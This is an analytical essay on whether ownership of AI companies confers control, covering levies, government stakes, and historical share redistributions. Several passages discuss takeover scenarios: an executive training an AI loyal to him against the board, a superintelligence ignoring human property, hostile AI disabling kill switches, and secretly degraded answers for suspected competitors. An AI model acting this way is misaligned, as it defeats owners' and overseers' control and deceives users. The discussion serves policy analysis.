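A company can avoid a state's rules about shareholders by reincorporating in another state, because those rules come from the state where it is incorporated, even if its offices are elsewhere. It can't avoid a federal levy this way. Musk moved SpaceX's incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down his earlier Tesla pay package.

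Delaware earns a lot of its revenue from company fees, and it has responded by making its law friendlier to controlling holders. In 2024 it allowed companies to sign contracts that give shareholders a veto over board decisions, months after a court had rejected the agreement mentioned earlier. In 2025 it narrowed the definition of a controller. A holder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect a majority of the board now counts as a controller only with at least a third of the votes and power over management, so the 17% holder in the 2014 case would no longer qualify. Controllers can also now protect most of their own deals with the company from lawsuits by getting the approval of either independent directors or unconnected shareholders. Earlier court decisions had required both for full protection.

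In *Who Will Control AI?*, Renta (2025) calls this a race to the bottom. She writes for Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigns for stricter rules. Defenders of the 2025 law say it gives companies clearer rules and stops wasteful lawsuits. They may be right, but her account still makes it hard to believe that a state would act alone against founders. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz moved to Nevada even after Delaware's changes, and Texas now lets companies bar lawsuits by shareholders with small stakes.

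Delaware probably has a clearer legal right than Congress to abolish extra votes, because its company law reserves the power to change the rules for existing companies. But the state's revenue depends on not using that power against founders.

Moving abroad is harder for the companies. Sanders's bill would treat some foreign companies as American if they left to avoid the tax, and Altman proposed a test based on how much revenue a company earns in the United States. The largest developers also rely on American data centres, staff and customers. But the founders of a new company could more easily choose another country before they had much to lose.

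Sanders's threshold gives even American companies a reason to stay below it. A developer with AI receipts of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half of its shares. Many founders would rather stop growing, or sell to a company that had already given up its shares. A gradual rate would avoid this problem.

### Announcing a levy early or late

Suppose an investor can pay $100 million for shares that have a 1% chance of being worth $20 billion in ten years and will otherwise be worthless. On average they will be worth $200 million. Altman's levy would reduce that to about $155 million, and a single 5% issue would reduce it to $190 million. A 50% issue would reduce it to $100 million, so the investor would expect only to break even after ten years of risk, and would refuse.

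Announcing a levy early prevents some investments, but it doesn't surprise anyone, and people who buy later pay a lower price because they know about it. A late, unexpected levy can't discourage investments already made, but investors who think one might come will invest less from the beginning. As the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), investors will expect governments to break their promises if governments gain by doing so once the capital exists.

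Delay also shifts the cost of a levy onto the wrong people. The longer Congress waits, the more of it falls on savers who bought their shares from early stakeholders. If someone bought SpaceX shares at $135 and a surprise levy then took half the company in new shares, each of their shares would be worth about $67.50, even if the company lost no value. An early investor who had paid $1 a share would still have a huge profit, and one who had sold at the listing would pay nothing.

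Altman's timetable avoids some of these problems. Congress would pass the law in advance, but the full 2.5% would apply only after the economy had grown by half. That much growth took 13 years in the period before 2019, but would take a little over two if AI raised growth to 20% a year. Investors would pay little if AI fell short of their expectations and more if it transformed the economy.

Altman worried more that the levy would give companies a reason to pay larger dividends instead of building new products or data centres. Each year the levy takes 2.5% of whatever remains in a company, but nothing from money already paid to shareholders.

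People disagree about whether less investment would be bad. American Action Forum worries that government directors would slow innovation, while Sanders wants the public to be able to slow it. Someone who thinks developers are racing dangerously could welcome the drop in investment that an investor regards as the main drawback. But an American levy would slow American companies most and would not slow a Chinese competitor.

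### The regulator as shareholder

A government that owns part of a company has a reason to protect it. DeHaven told CBS News that a referee with a stake in the teams creates "a whole host of problems", and Leddy reports that DeHaven warned that the government also buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies. In June 2026 the government suspended access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company*, and it also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both decisions could have cost the government money if it had owned shares in those companies.

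Federal corporate tax already takes 21% of profits. A 5% stake would give the government 5% of what is left, raising its total claim to only about 25%. The 50% stake in Sanders's bill would raise it to about 60%.

Taxes apply to all companies, however, so they don't give officials a reason to prefer one developer to another, whereas a government stake in OpenAI alone would. Equal stakes in all the large developers would mostly solve that problem, but the government would still have a reason to protect them from newcomers it had no stake in.

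Voters could lose more from regulation if the public held a larger stake. If a safety rule lowered the companies' value by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and each American's yearly payment would fall by about $100. Politicians might find that loss harder to defend than one that fell only on billionaires.

AI companies may want this protection. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. The Decoder notes that a government stake would make a bailout more likely if OpenAI ran out of money. Sanders's bill forbids the fund from rescuing a failing company, but Congress could still rescue one with other money.

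American Action Forum also objects that having the same owner on every company's board could weaken competition, because the fund would gain if rival developers stopped undercutting one another. This shared ownership might improve safety, since a fund that owns half of every company gains nothing when one of them releases a risky model first, and so has less reason to race than any founder does. But the bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competing companies. That may prevent it from making all the developers slow down together, which is the most useful thing such an owner could do.

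The government could reduce the conflict of interest by holding non-voting shares through an independent fund. This would remove its power to favour a company from inside, but also the public's say in the company. Norway's fund avoids much of the problem by investing only abroad, in companies that Norway mostly doesn't regulate, but an American fund for American AI companies can't do that.

### What about everyone else?

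If AI's value comes from humanity's collective knowledge, an American fund pays the wrong group. Sanders's bill credits "humanity" with creating that value but would pay only people in the United States, about 4% of the world's population. Dividing the $350 billion among everyone alive would give each person about $43 a year. That would matter to the poorest people in the world, but few American voters would give up $1,000 for it.

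The bill would also take shares from foreign shareholders. If they owned a fifth of the companies, $1.4 trillion of Sanders's $7 trillion would come from them. This conflicts with Bostrom's plan for open global investment, which depends on foreign shareholders' trust. A small levy announced in advance would damage that trust less than a sudden one, because foreigners could account for it in the price they pay for shares.

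Defenders of a national fund can reply that no world government exists to collect a global levy, and that a national fund is better than leaving everything with the founders. The United States could also set aside part of its fund for poorer countries, but no current proposal does this.

Other governments could demand shares themselves. Altman's revenue test would work in any country where people pay for AI, so India or Brazil could require developers to hand over shares in proportion to their sales there. A country with a large market might succeed, since a developer would lose a lot by leaving. A small, poor country would have little to bargain with. The American government might also retaliate, as it threatened to when European countries taxed the revenue of American technology companies.

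## Whether shares would still carry power after transformative AI

Every plan to sell, give away or redistribute shares in AI companies assumes that shares will still matter once AI has transformed the economy. Doubters think they may not, because governments can overrule owners, and the people or AI systems that run the technology may ignore them. Competition could also leave AI companies with modest profits, and great abundance could make it matter little who owns more. If the doubters are right, shares will soon be worth much less than founders and reformers think.

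### Governments can overrule owners

A government can shut down an AI model without owning shares in the company that makes it. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter didn't specify the security concern, and the company had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls.

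Anthropic gave way within hours, and the government let Fable 5 return within three weeks. The model was available worldwide again by 1 July. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic's longer fight with the Pentagon began in February 2026, and neither side has given way. Dario Amodei refused to back down over his concern that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, and the government then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The label lets the Defense Department remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department, but it doesn't cover the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

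In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully under one statute. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold its exclusion of Anthropic under another. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the courts disagreed less than it seems, because the statutes set different tests. The first requires a bad motive, which Anthropic didn't have, while the appeals court read the second as requiring only a reasonable concern. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and the appeals court thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear a refusal during a military operation.

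The case is still open. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

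In both disputes the government could stop Anthropic from supplying a model, but it didn't take over the company, take away anyone's shares, or make Anthropic build what officials wanted. Anthropic's leaders still decided what to offer. The government's veto seriously limits shareholders' power, and it gives the government far more influence than the votes that would come with a 5% stake.

Governments sometimes override owners' control of their companies. President Truman seized America's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them within two months. Jack Ma had less protection in China, where regulators stopped the listing of his payments company, Ant Group, in November 2020, days after he had criticized them. In January 2023 Ant announced that his voting power would fall from about 53% to about 6%, with no change to any shareholder's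 economic interest.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks it "pretty likely" that governments will step in before AI can make inequality permanent. He expects them to demand that AI systems obey the government over the company that made them. He suggests asking officials to check now whether the models' written instructions put the government or the company first. If AI systems obeyed the government, founders' votes would matter less, but whoever runs the government would gain enormous power. In a dictatorship, or in a democracy where AI owners have bought enough influence, this might not help the public.

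### Owners may not control the people who run the systems

Managers know much more about a company than the shareholders who depend on them. Beren (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that this gap already limits most owners to preventing the worst abuses, since people who invest in hundreds of companies have little reason to study any one of them. If AI systems ran companies faster than humans could follow, owners might keep their legal rights long after they had stopped making the real decisions.

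This is a good argument about people who own index funds, but a poor one about Elon Musk, who both manages SpaceX and controls its votes. It gives the public a reason to doubt that buying shares will bring influence, but not much reason to stop worrying about founders.

People outside a company can also change its decisions without any votes. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes an Anthropic policy that could secretly make Claude's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed it after researchers complained. Konwinski objects that Anthropic thought the decision was its own to make. Wider share ownership wouldn't obviously have helped, because shareholders don't vote on such details.

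The person in charge might also refuse to leave. *On owning galaxies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks whether a chief executive who had trained a superintelligent AI to obey him personally would step down because the board had a legal right to dismiss him. Alexander, whom the essay criticizes, replied in the comments that a chief executive would struggle to train such an AI. He argued that Sam Altman, for example, would have to replace OpenAI's alignment researchers with loyal and extremely competent people, who would then need months to change every important model without anyone warning the government. Alexander added that two or three earlier teams had quit, criticized Altman and founded competitors.

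Other commenters answered that Stalin took power largely by appointing loyal people, and that a whole company might train its AI to serve the company against everyone else. Alexander's reply is convincing as long as many people must cooperate to train a model, but it gets weaker as AI systems take over that work, because fewer people would then be able to object.

Alexander expects developers to instruct their AI systems to serve users, obey the law and defer to some kind of corporate board, which could change the instructions. If so, the right to elect that board would be one of the most valuable things anyone could own. Automation might even strengthen the board's control. OpenAI's directors couldn't keep Altman out in 2023 because employees threatened to leave with him, but AI systems that deferred to the board wouldn't make that threat.

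### A share is only as good as its enforcement

Property depends on somebody being willing to use force to protect it. *On owning galaxies* points out that the Aztecs' gold didn't help them against better-armed Spaniards, and it argues that a superintelligent AI would have as little reason to respect human claims. Several such systems might respect one another's property without respecting ours. *Dos Capital* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

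Enforcement could also weaken before any AI takes over. *Keeping capital is the challenge* argues that as AI makes convincing fakes common, people may find it harder to prove what they own or to check that they are getting everything they are owed.

Beren thinks owners could lose their position even if everyone obeyed the law. Aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and most of the political power, but over the next century or two they fell behind industrialists, because most of the growth came from new kinds of business. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, everyone who already owns something gets a fraction *c* of the new wealth and newcomers get the rest. After *n* doublings, the original owners' share of all wealth is

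((1 + *c*) / 2)^*n*.

Beren guesses that existing owners get less than half of new wealth today. If half of the new wealth from each doubling went to everyone who already owned wealth, in proportion to their holdings, the original owners would have under 6% of all wealth after ten doublings, though they would be about 58 times as rich as at the start. If 99% went to existing owners, the original owners would still have about 95%.

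The newcomers in Beren's argument are AI systems that earn and keep their own money. If people own the AI systems that start new companies, as *Capital in the 22nd Century* assumes, the profits go to those people and the original owners' share may hardly shrink. How much that share shrinks therefore depends heavily on whether the law lets AI systems own property. *Dos Capital* warns that if AI systems can own property, they will probably end up with all the capital, because they will be the best investors.

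Alexander agrees that nobody gets anything if AI escapes human control. But if AI does what its developers intend, he thinks money could stay valuable because company leaders and policymakers are rich people who benefit from the present system, and hardly anyone will have time to replace it during such a fast change.

Doubt about whether property rights will survive therefore lowers the stakes of redistribution, but it doesn't settle whether redistribution is a good idea. Someone who gives human property rights a 20% chance of surviving should care a fifth as much about who owns AI shares as someone who is certain they will survive, which could still be a great deal. Shares might also matter before property rights collapse, because owning them gives people some say in who trains the first systems that could ignore those rights.

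Owners could also have physical control over their capital. Trammell and Ho rank ways to share AI's wealth by how much control over capital they give citizens. Cash payments rank near the bottom, a public wealth fund gives more control, and shares in citizens' own names usually give more still. The top-ranked scheme lets each citizen own some equipment and shut it down with a "kill switch", much as workers can strike today. Trammell and Ho admit that this could be immensely dangerous for critical infrastructure, and they offer it mainly to illustrate the principle. The switches might work against a government that broke its promises, but a hostile superintelligence would presumably disable them first.

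### Competition could give the gains to customers

AI could transform the economy without making AI companies very profitable, because a company's profit depends on how much better its model is than the next best one, not on how useful AI is. Suppose the best model does a job worth $100 to a customer, a free model that anyone can download does a version worth $90, and each costs $5 to run. The free model leaves the customer $85 better off, so the leading company can charge at most $15. After running costs, the company makes $10 and the customer is still $85 better off.

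Earlier inventions support the doubters. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Alexander also notes that IBM did not get rich from the computing revolution, nor did Yahoo from the internet.

Prices for a given quality of AI have fallen fast. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. In October 2025, the research organization Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. Both figures predate the strongest models of 2026. Developers have kept some of those models from the public, so the gap may be wider now.

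Until recently, suppliers made much more money than developers. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, the chip maker Nvidia made $73 billion of profit on $130 billion of revenue. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI reportedly had $4.3 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $7.8 billion. Rapidly growing companies often lose money on purpose, so the loss is weak evidence of what OpenAI could eventually earn.

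Investors expect large profits. If Anthropic's shares eventually trade at 25 times yearly earnings, the company must earn about $80 billion a year to justify its first-day value of $2 trillion. But that is less than 0.1% of world output. The share price is evidence that Anthropic will be very successful, but it is almost no evidence about whether the company will dominate the economy.

Developers could earn a fortune even if they kept only a small fraction of the gains from AI. If AI added $100 trillion a year to world output and developers kept 2.2% of it, they would earn $2.2 trillion a year. Developers could also avoid competition by using their best systems themselves instead of selling access to them. They would benefit especially if those systems could speed up their next round of AI research and so extend their lead.

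Competition between AI developers also wouldn't necessarily help people who own nothing. Even if it kept developers' profits modest, the owners of robots, factories and data centres could still collect most of the income. Competition is therefore a good reason to doubt that OpenAI's or Anthropic's shareholders will end up with most of the wealth, but a weaker reason to expect equality.

### Would abundance make ownership unimportant?

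In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander makes fun of well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear they must get rich now or join a "permanent underclass". He thinks extinction and shared abundance are both much more likely than a world owned by a few oligarchs. Even in that world, he jokes, his readers would at worst own a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

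Alexander set out the serious version of his argument in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grew 100-fold and shares grew with it, $25,000 of shares would become $2.5 million. People with no shares could live as well as they do now if governments and charities redistributed 1% of wealth, since 1% of that economy would be as big as the whole economy today. Americans already redistribute about 27% of income through government and charity. He admits that workers whose jobs disappear early, possibly a large group, could have a very bad time before the growth arrives.

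The arithmetic suggests that keeping everyone comfortable would be cheap, but not that the people in control would choose to pay for it. *Dos Capital* calls such payments charity once the recipients have no bargaining power.

*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* argues that unequal ownership would be bad even if everyone were rich. It responds to a scenario in which the distribution of wealth before AGI permanently determines who owns galaxies. A tenth mansion adds little to anyone's life, but if energy and computing power can extend life, someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. The essay also notes that poor people in rich countries still die because they can't afford medicine or housing. It suggests giving everyone an unsellable claim on resources in space, or leaving most of those resources for later generations to allocate.

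The part about galaxies is very speculative. A commenter on the same essay gives the more familiar reason to care about inequality, which is that wealth buys political power. Alexander calls coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny elite "serious concerns", but regards them as questions about democracy and freedom, not about whether his readers will be poor.

He and his critics therefore disagree less than they seem to. Growth can make everyone more comfortable, so material wealth is a weak reason to redistribute AI shares if some other policy guarantees a decent income. But votes always add up to 100%, so growth can't give everyone more say in how a company uses its AI. Even a very wealthy person without a vote would have to live with whatever the company's controlling shareholders decided.

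### What doubters would do instead

Trammell and Patel would rely mainly on high, progressive taxes on capital, with extra taxes on large inheritances and as much international coordination as possible. Taxing natural resources would do less damage to growth, but natural resources currently earn only about 5% of world income. Trammell and Patel also mention requiring rich people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. The economist Tom Holden, quoted in *Dos Capital*, would tax consumption instead, to avoid discouraging investment.

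People who trust competition could use antitrust law to stop leading developers from merging with rivals or buying control of essential suppliers. This would help keep profits down, but it might also make developers race harder.

Regulators could also supervise how companies use AI internally. A 2025 California law, SB 53, already requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A stronger law could let inspectors check who can give orders to the most powerful models.

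Konwinski wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a research commons where scientists could work on advanced AI without joining a private developer. He accepts that the commons would have a smaller budget than private developers have. Beren would forbid AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human direction.

Most of these policies need a government that can still make powerful people obey. Anyone who expects courts to stop enforcing shareholders' rights can't also count on them to enforce a wealth tax on those shareholders. Doubt about whether property rights will hold is therefore a reason to protect democratic government and human control of AI first, and it doesn't favour taxes over share redistribution.

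### How to tell who is right

Shares would keep most of their power if governments obeyed the law, AI systems deferred to lawful boards and a few developers stayed far ahead. They would lose much of it if officials gave AI systems orders directly, if the systems obeyed whoever had trained them, or if cheap rivals stayed close behind. Some of these conditions could hold without the others. If AI systems deferred to boards but competition was strong, for example, founders would be less rich but would still run their companies.

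| What to watch | Evidence that shares will matter | Evidence that they won't |
|---|---|---|
| Clashes with governments | Courts stop officials from commanding a company, and its board decides what to supply | Officials direct staff or models over the board's objections |
| Models' instructions | Models defer to the board that shareholders elect | Models defer to the government, or their developers can't make them defer to anyone |
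| Dismissal of a chief executive | Control of the strongest systems passes to the successor | The old chief executive, or the staff, keep control of them |
| Prices and profits | The leader charges far more than it costs to run its models, for years | Open models match the leader within months and prices fall close to cost |
| Property law | Only people and organizations under human control own assets | AI systems hold and invest money for themselves |

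Prices and profits will probably provide the earliest evidence of whether shares still carry power, since anyone can track them each quarter. It is much harder to observe whether a powerful AI system would obey a board, because nobody can be sure until the board tries to take control from someone who wants to keep it. If that attempt failed, shareholders would have no other way to enforce their votes.

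## Whether spreading shares spreads control: the record of earlier cases

Even if courts keep enforcing shareholders' rights and AI systems obey the boards that shareholders elect, giving shares to more people would spread control only if those people could vote, kept their shares and agreed often enough to win votes. Governments have broken up companies, confiscated family holdings, handed out vouchers for shares and limited large shareholders' votes. Most of these measures gave more people a claim on profits, but control usually stayed where it was or passed to another small group.

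### Standard Oil: more companies, the same owners

When John D. Rockefeller and his partners incorporated Standard Oil in 1870, he got 2,667 of the first 10,000 shares, according to WellWiki's *Standard Oil*. Four decades later he still owned about a quarter of the business. Standard Oil had survived an Ohio court's 1892 order to dissolve its trust by selling 64 of its companies to 20 others that it kept, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court orders Standard Oil breakup*. EBSCO adds that the same people sat on the boards of the supposedly separate companies.

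In *U.S. v. Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey* (1909), a federal court found that the parent company managed its subsidiaries' trade "as the trade and business of a single person". The Supreme Court upheld the break-up in May 1911, and the parent distributed its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings, so someone with 25% of the parent got 25% of its stake in each subsidiary. Rockefeller's economic stake and voting power therefore stayed the same.

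The break-up also made Rockefeller richer, which Today in History's *Supreme Court Breaks Standard Oil* calls its greatest irony. Ron Chernow's biography *Titan* (1998) puts his fortune at about $300 million in 1911 and $900 million in 1913. Investors could now see how much the subsidiaries earned, but Americans were also buying much more petrol, so the break-up explains only part of the increase.

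The family could still win a fight for control eighteen years later. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr. wanted to remove the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana, one of the successors, for his part in a political scandal. The Rockefellers and their foundations had only about 15% of the shares, but Rockefeller won with almost 60% of all the votes. He had to campaign for them, and might have lost if other shareholders had liked the chairman better. Inheritance, gifts and sales eventually dispersed the family's holdings, though this took much longer than the lawsuit. Today no shareholder controls ExxonMobil, the largest successor.

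A similar break-up of SpaceX would leave Elon Musk with 82.4% of the votes in both a rocket company and an AI company, if they kept the present share classes. It might still be useful, because two smaller companies could each do less harm. American courts can also order an owner to give up shares. In 1961 the Supreme Court made the chemical company du Pont give up its 23% stake in General Motors. But a court can do this only if someone has violated competition law, and a founder's large stake isn't a violation in itself.

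### Japan: the families lost control, but the public didn't keep it

Before the Second World War, a few families, including the Mitsui and the Iwasaki of Mitsubishi, controlled much of Japanese industry through holding companies. The American occupation authorities blamed these conglomerates, called zaibatsu, for supporting militarism and decided to dismantle them. *The Holding Company Liquidation Commission Ordinance*, issued in 1946, created a body to take over the holding companies' securities and sell them "with a view to democratizing" ownership.

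The families received government bonds that they couldn't sell for ten years, and inflation soon destroyed most of the bonds' value. A one-off wealth tax with a top rate of 90% took much of what remained. The occupation also barred family members and more than a thousand senior executives from their jobs. Employees could buy the confiscated shares first, then local residents and the general public, and one person could normally buy no more than 1% of a company.

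Individuals held about 69% of Japanese shares in 1949, up from about 53% in 1945, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. But many of the new shareholders were poor, and share prices fell soon after the Tokyo exchange reopened in 1949, so a lot of them sold. Individuals held less than half of all shares by 1960 and less than a third by 1980.

Managers wanted to gather up the shares because they feared takeovers now that no family protected them. Some companies secretly and illegally bought their own shares. After the occupation ended in 1952 and the rules on shareholdings between companies loosened, former zaibatsu companies started buying one another's shares. That same year a speculator acquired about a third of a property company descended from Mitsubishi's old headquarters, and other Mitsubishi companies had to buy him out.

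Small stakes were enough to protect managers. Suppose ten companies each own 3% of each of the other nine. Friendly managers then control 27% of the votes in every company without investing any of their own money. If all ten companies also agree never to sell to an outsider, a hostile buyer needs nearly 70% of the remaining shares to get a majority.

Japan's small group of hereditary owners never recovered their position, but the public mostly did not take their place. Salaried managers and banks ran the companies instead. This is one of the most encouraging cases on record for someone mainly worried that a few founders will have lasting power. But the reformers had the backing of an occupying army, and the owners had just been on the losing side of a war.

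### Czech vouchers and the investment funds

Czechoslovakia began with a nearly equal distribution. From 1992, any adult could pay about 1,000 crowns, roughly a week's wage, for a book of points to bid for shares in state companies. According to *Investment Privatization*, a study of the Czech and Russian programmes, selling to foreigners would have brought expertise but carried political costs, while spreading shares among millions of citizens risked "a vacuum of governance".

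Private investment funds soon persuaded most participants to hand over their voucher points. Harvard Capital and Consulting, which had no connection with the university, advertised that it would pay people ten times the price of their voucher book after a year and a day, and other funds made similar offers. About 8 million of the country's 10.4 million people took part in the voucher scheme, and funds held nearly 70% of Czech shares, as IR Impact's *Governance Czech-Up* (1996) reported. About 15 funds owned two thirds of the shares listed in Prague.

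Citizens owned shares in the funds, but the funds' managers voted the shares the funds held in companies. Banks ran many of the largest funds, and the state held large stakes in the banks, so the government could still influence some privatized companies.

Fund managers often had little reason to use their votes well. Suppose a fund owns 10% of a factory and its managers receive 2% of the fund's value each year. If they work to make the factory worth $10 million more, the fund gains $1 million and their yearly fee rises by $20,000. If they instead persuade the factory to overpay a company of their own by $1 million, they keep the $1 million, while the fund loses $100,000 and their fee falls by $2,000. Czechs called this kind of theft "tunnelling", and it became common enough that economists elsewhere adopted the word. Harvard's founder, Viktor Kožený, left the country, and in 2010 a Czech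 court convicted him in his absence of defrauding the funds' shareholders.

Ownership of Czech companies kept concentrating after voucher privatization. *Firm Ownership Structures* (Kočenda and Valachy, 2002) followed privatized companies from 1996 to 1999 and found that every type of owner except banks increased the concentration of its holdings, with investment funds and similar companies increasing it most on average. A related study, *Development of Ownership Structure and its Effect on Performance* (Kočenda), found the largest gains among industrial companies, so it isn't clear which type of owner gained most. It also found that the largest single owner usually had the decisive say, but that concentration by itself didn't explain how well companies performed. The Czech experience is better evidence that dispersed votes end up with a few owners than that companies need one dominant owner.

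### Russia: managers first, then bankers

Russia gave vouchers to almost every citizen in 1992, nearly 150 million people. Unlike Czech vouchers, these could legally be sold for cash. Many people sold theirs for less than $20 because they needed the money or doubted that the shares would be worth anything. Others gave theirs to funds that disappeared.

At most companies the staff could choose a scheme that let them buy 51% of the votes cheaply. By 1994, managers and workers together owned about two thirds of the average privatized company. But employees who depended on a manager for their wages, and often for their housing, rarely voted against that manager. Managers also bought shares from their workers at low prices, and some kept outsiders off the shareholder register.

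The best-known Russian fortunes came from a different transaction. In late 1995 the government needed cash and borrowed it from a few banks, with stakes in about a dozen large companies as security. As was widely expected, the government defaulted. The banks then sold the shares, mostly to businesses connected with themselves. Vladimir Potanin's bank got 38% of Norilsk Nickel, with 51% of the votes, for a loan of $170 million. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank lent $159 million against 45% of the oil company Yukos. Banks organized auctions in which they also bid, and excluded several rivals on technical grounds.

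In *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Treisman argues that people exaggerate the importance of these sales. They involved only a small part of Russian industry, and the new owners later ran several of the companies better than their Soviet-era managers had. He may be right about efficiency, but one bank still gained 51% of Norilsk without a fair auction.

Members of the public had never owned these shares individually. The government had held them, supposedly on the public's behalf, and gave them up when it was short of money before an election. A public wealth fund that owned half of every AI company would hold similar controlling blocks. A law could forbid the fund from selling them, but a future government that wanted cash or powerful allies could try to change the law.

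### Sweden's plan to buy out capitalism slowly

Sweden's main trade union confederation, LO, adopted the most ambitious peacetime plan in a democracy to redistribute shares. Its chief economist, Rudolf Meidner, proposed in 1975 that companies with more than fifty or a hundred employees pay 10% to 20% of their profits in new shares to funds run by the unions. According to *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists* (Westerberg, 2022), Meidner wanted to give workers more influence, reduce inequality of wealth, and compensate workers at very profitable companies who had accepted lower wages than they could have demanded. He said openly that he wanted to take away the old owners' power and that regulation wasn't enough.

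Suppose a company earns 10% of its value each year and issues shares worth 20% of that profit. The funds receive new shares equal to 2% of the company every year, so after *n* years the other shareholders own

1 / 1.02^*n*.

The funds would own half of the company when 1.02^*n* reaches 2, after about 35 years. They would own 30%, which is often enough for effective control when turnout is low, after about 18 years. If Sweden had started in 1976, its unions would have owned half of such a company by 2011.

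| Yearly profit as a fraction of the company's value | Years until the funds own 30% | Years until they own 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | 18 |
| 10% | 18 | 35 |
| 4% | 45 | 87 |
| No profit | Never | Never |

The plan works slowly at companies that investors value for their future profits. An AI developer whose shares cost 25 times yearly earnings is in the 4% row, and one that spends all its revenue on computers is in the last row. Altman's levy avoids this problem because it is based on a company's value instead of its profits.

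Companies never had to issue the shares. Business opposed the plan fiercely, and the Social Democratic leaders thought it was too radical to win an election. By 1981 they had replaced it with funds that would buy ordinary shares at market prices. The five regional funds that began in 1984 got their money from a small payroll charge and a tax on profits, and were to receive new money only until 1990. Union representatives held seven of the nine seats on each board, but no fund could have more than 8% of the votes in a listed company. A fund could pass up to half of its votes in a company to the local union, or at most 4% of the company's total.

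At the end of 1991 the funds together owned 2.6% of the Stockholm stock exchange and were its eighth largest owner. The five funds could in theory have combined their votes, up to 40% of a company, but never did. Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992), in *Swedish wage-earner funds*, found that small holdings and the seven-year limit on new money kept workers from gaining much influence. They also thought the funds had generally met their financial targets, but Westerberg, who had access to the funds' archives and later results, concludes that the funds fell slightly short.

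The centre-right government that took office in 1991 abolished Sweden's wage earner funds. nordics.info's *Wage earner funds in Sweden, 1960s & 70s* notes that the Social Democrats had won the bitter 1985 election with the funds in place, so voters' hostility alone hadn't ended them. Westerberg shows that the 1991 government acted mainly for ideological reasons. It gave the money to research foundations and venture capital funds, partly so that a later Social Democratic government could not restore the old system.

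Historians disagree about why the original plan failed. Westerberg emphasizes the employers' campaign, which brought at least 75,000 people onto the streets in October 1983. Between September 1981 and August 1982, public opposition rose from 38% to 57% while support fell from 27% to 15%. An essay in New Politics instead blames the unions for being too centralized. White-collar unions had also preferred individual accounts. These explanations are compatible, because a plan that transferred power to union officials gave ordinary workers little to defend. In 1991 the funds held about 2,300 kronor (a few hundred dollars) per Swede, but no Swede had an individual share or account in them.

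Meidner had foreseen part of the difficulty. When private owners lost their central role, he wrote, "there will be a power vacuum". He proposed that union-controlled funds fill it, so even if his plan had fully succeeded, control would have moved from one fairly small group to another. Union members could at least have voted for their leaders, which most shareholders of a founder-controlled company cannot do.

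### Limits on each holder's votes

A company can also limit a large holder's votes without redistributing shares. The English East India Company at first gave each member one vote, however much he had invested, until the rules changed in 1657. Gialdroni (2020) calls the company "democratic" only at this very early stage. By the middle of the eighteenth century, anyone with £500 of stock had one vote, and owning more brought no extra votes.

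Rich shareholders got around the limit of one vote each by lending stock to friends in blocks of £500. Robert Clive, who had made a fortune as the East India Company's commander in Bengal, used about £100,000 this way before the election of directors in 1763, enough for 200 votes. His opponents did the same and won. In 1767 Parliament responded by requiring shareholders to hold stock for six months before they could vote. In 1773 it raised the period to a year and the minimum holding to £1,000, but it also allowed the largest holders up to four votes.

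Alexander Hamilton chose a sliding scale of votes for the first Bank of the United States in 1791. He thought that one vote per share would help a few people monopolize the bank, according to Holdsworth and Dewey (1910), in *The First and Second Banks of the United States*. One share gave one vote and a hundred gave twenty, and nobody could have more than thirty. Someone with 1,000 of the 25,000 shares owned 4% of the bank but had only 30 votes. The same shares would have carried 200 votes if divided equally among ten friends, and 1,000 votes if divided equally among a thousand.

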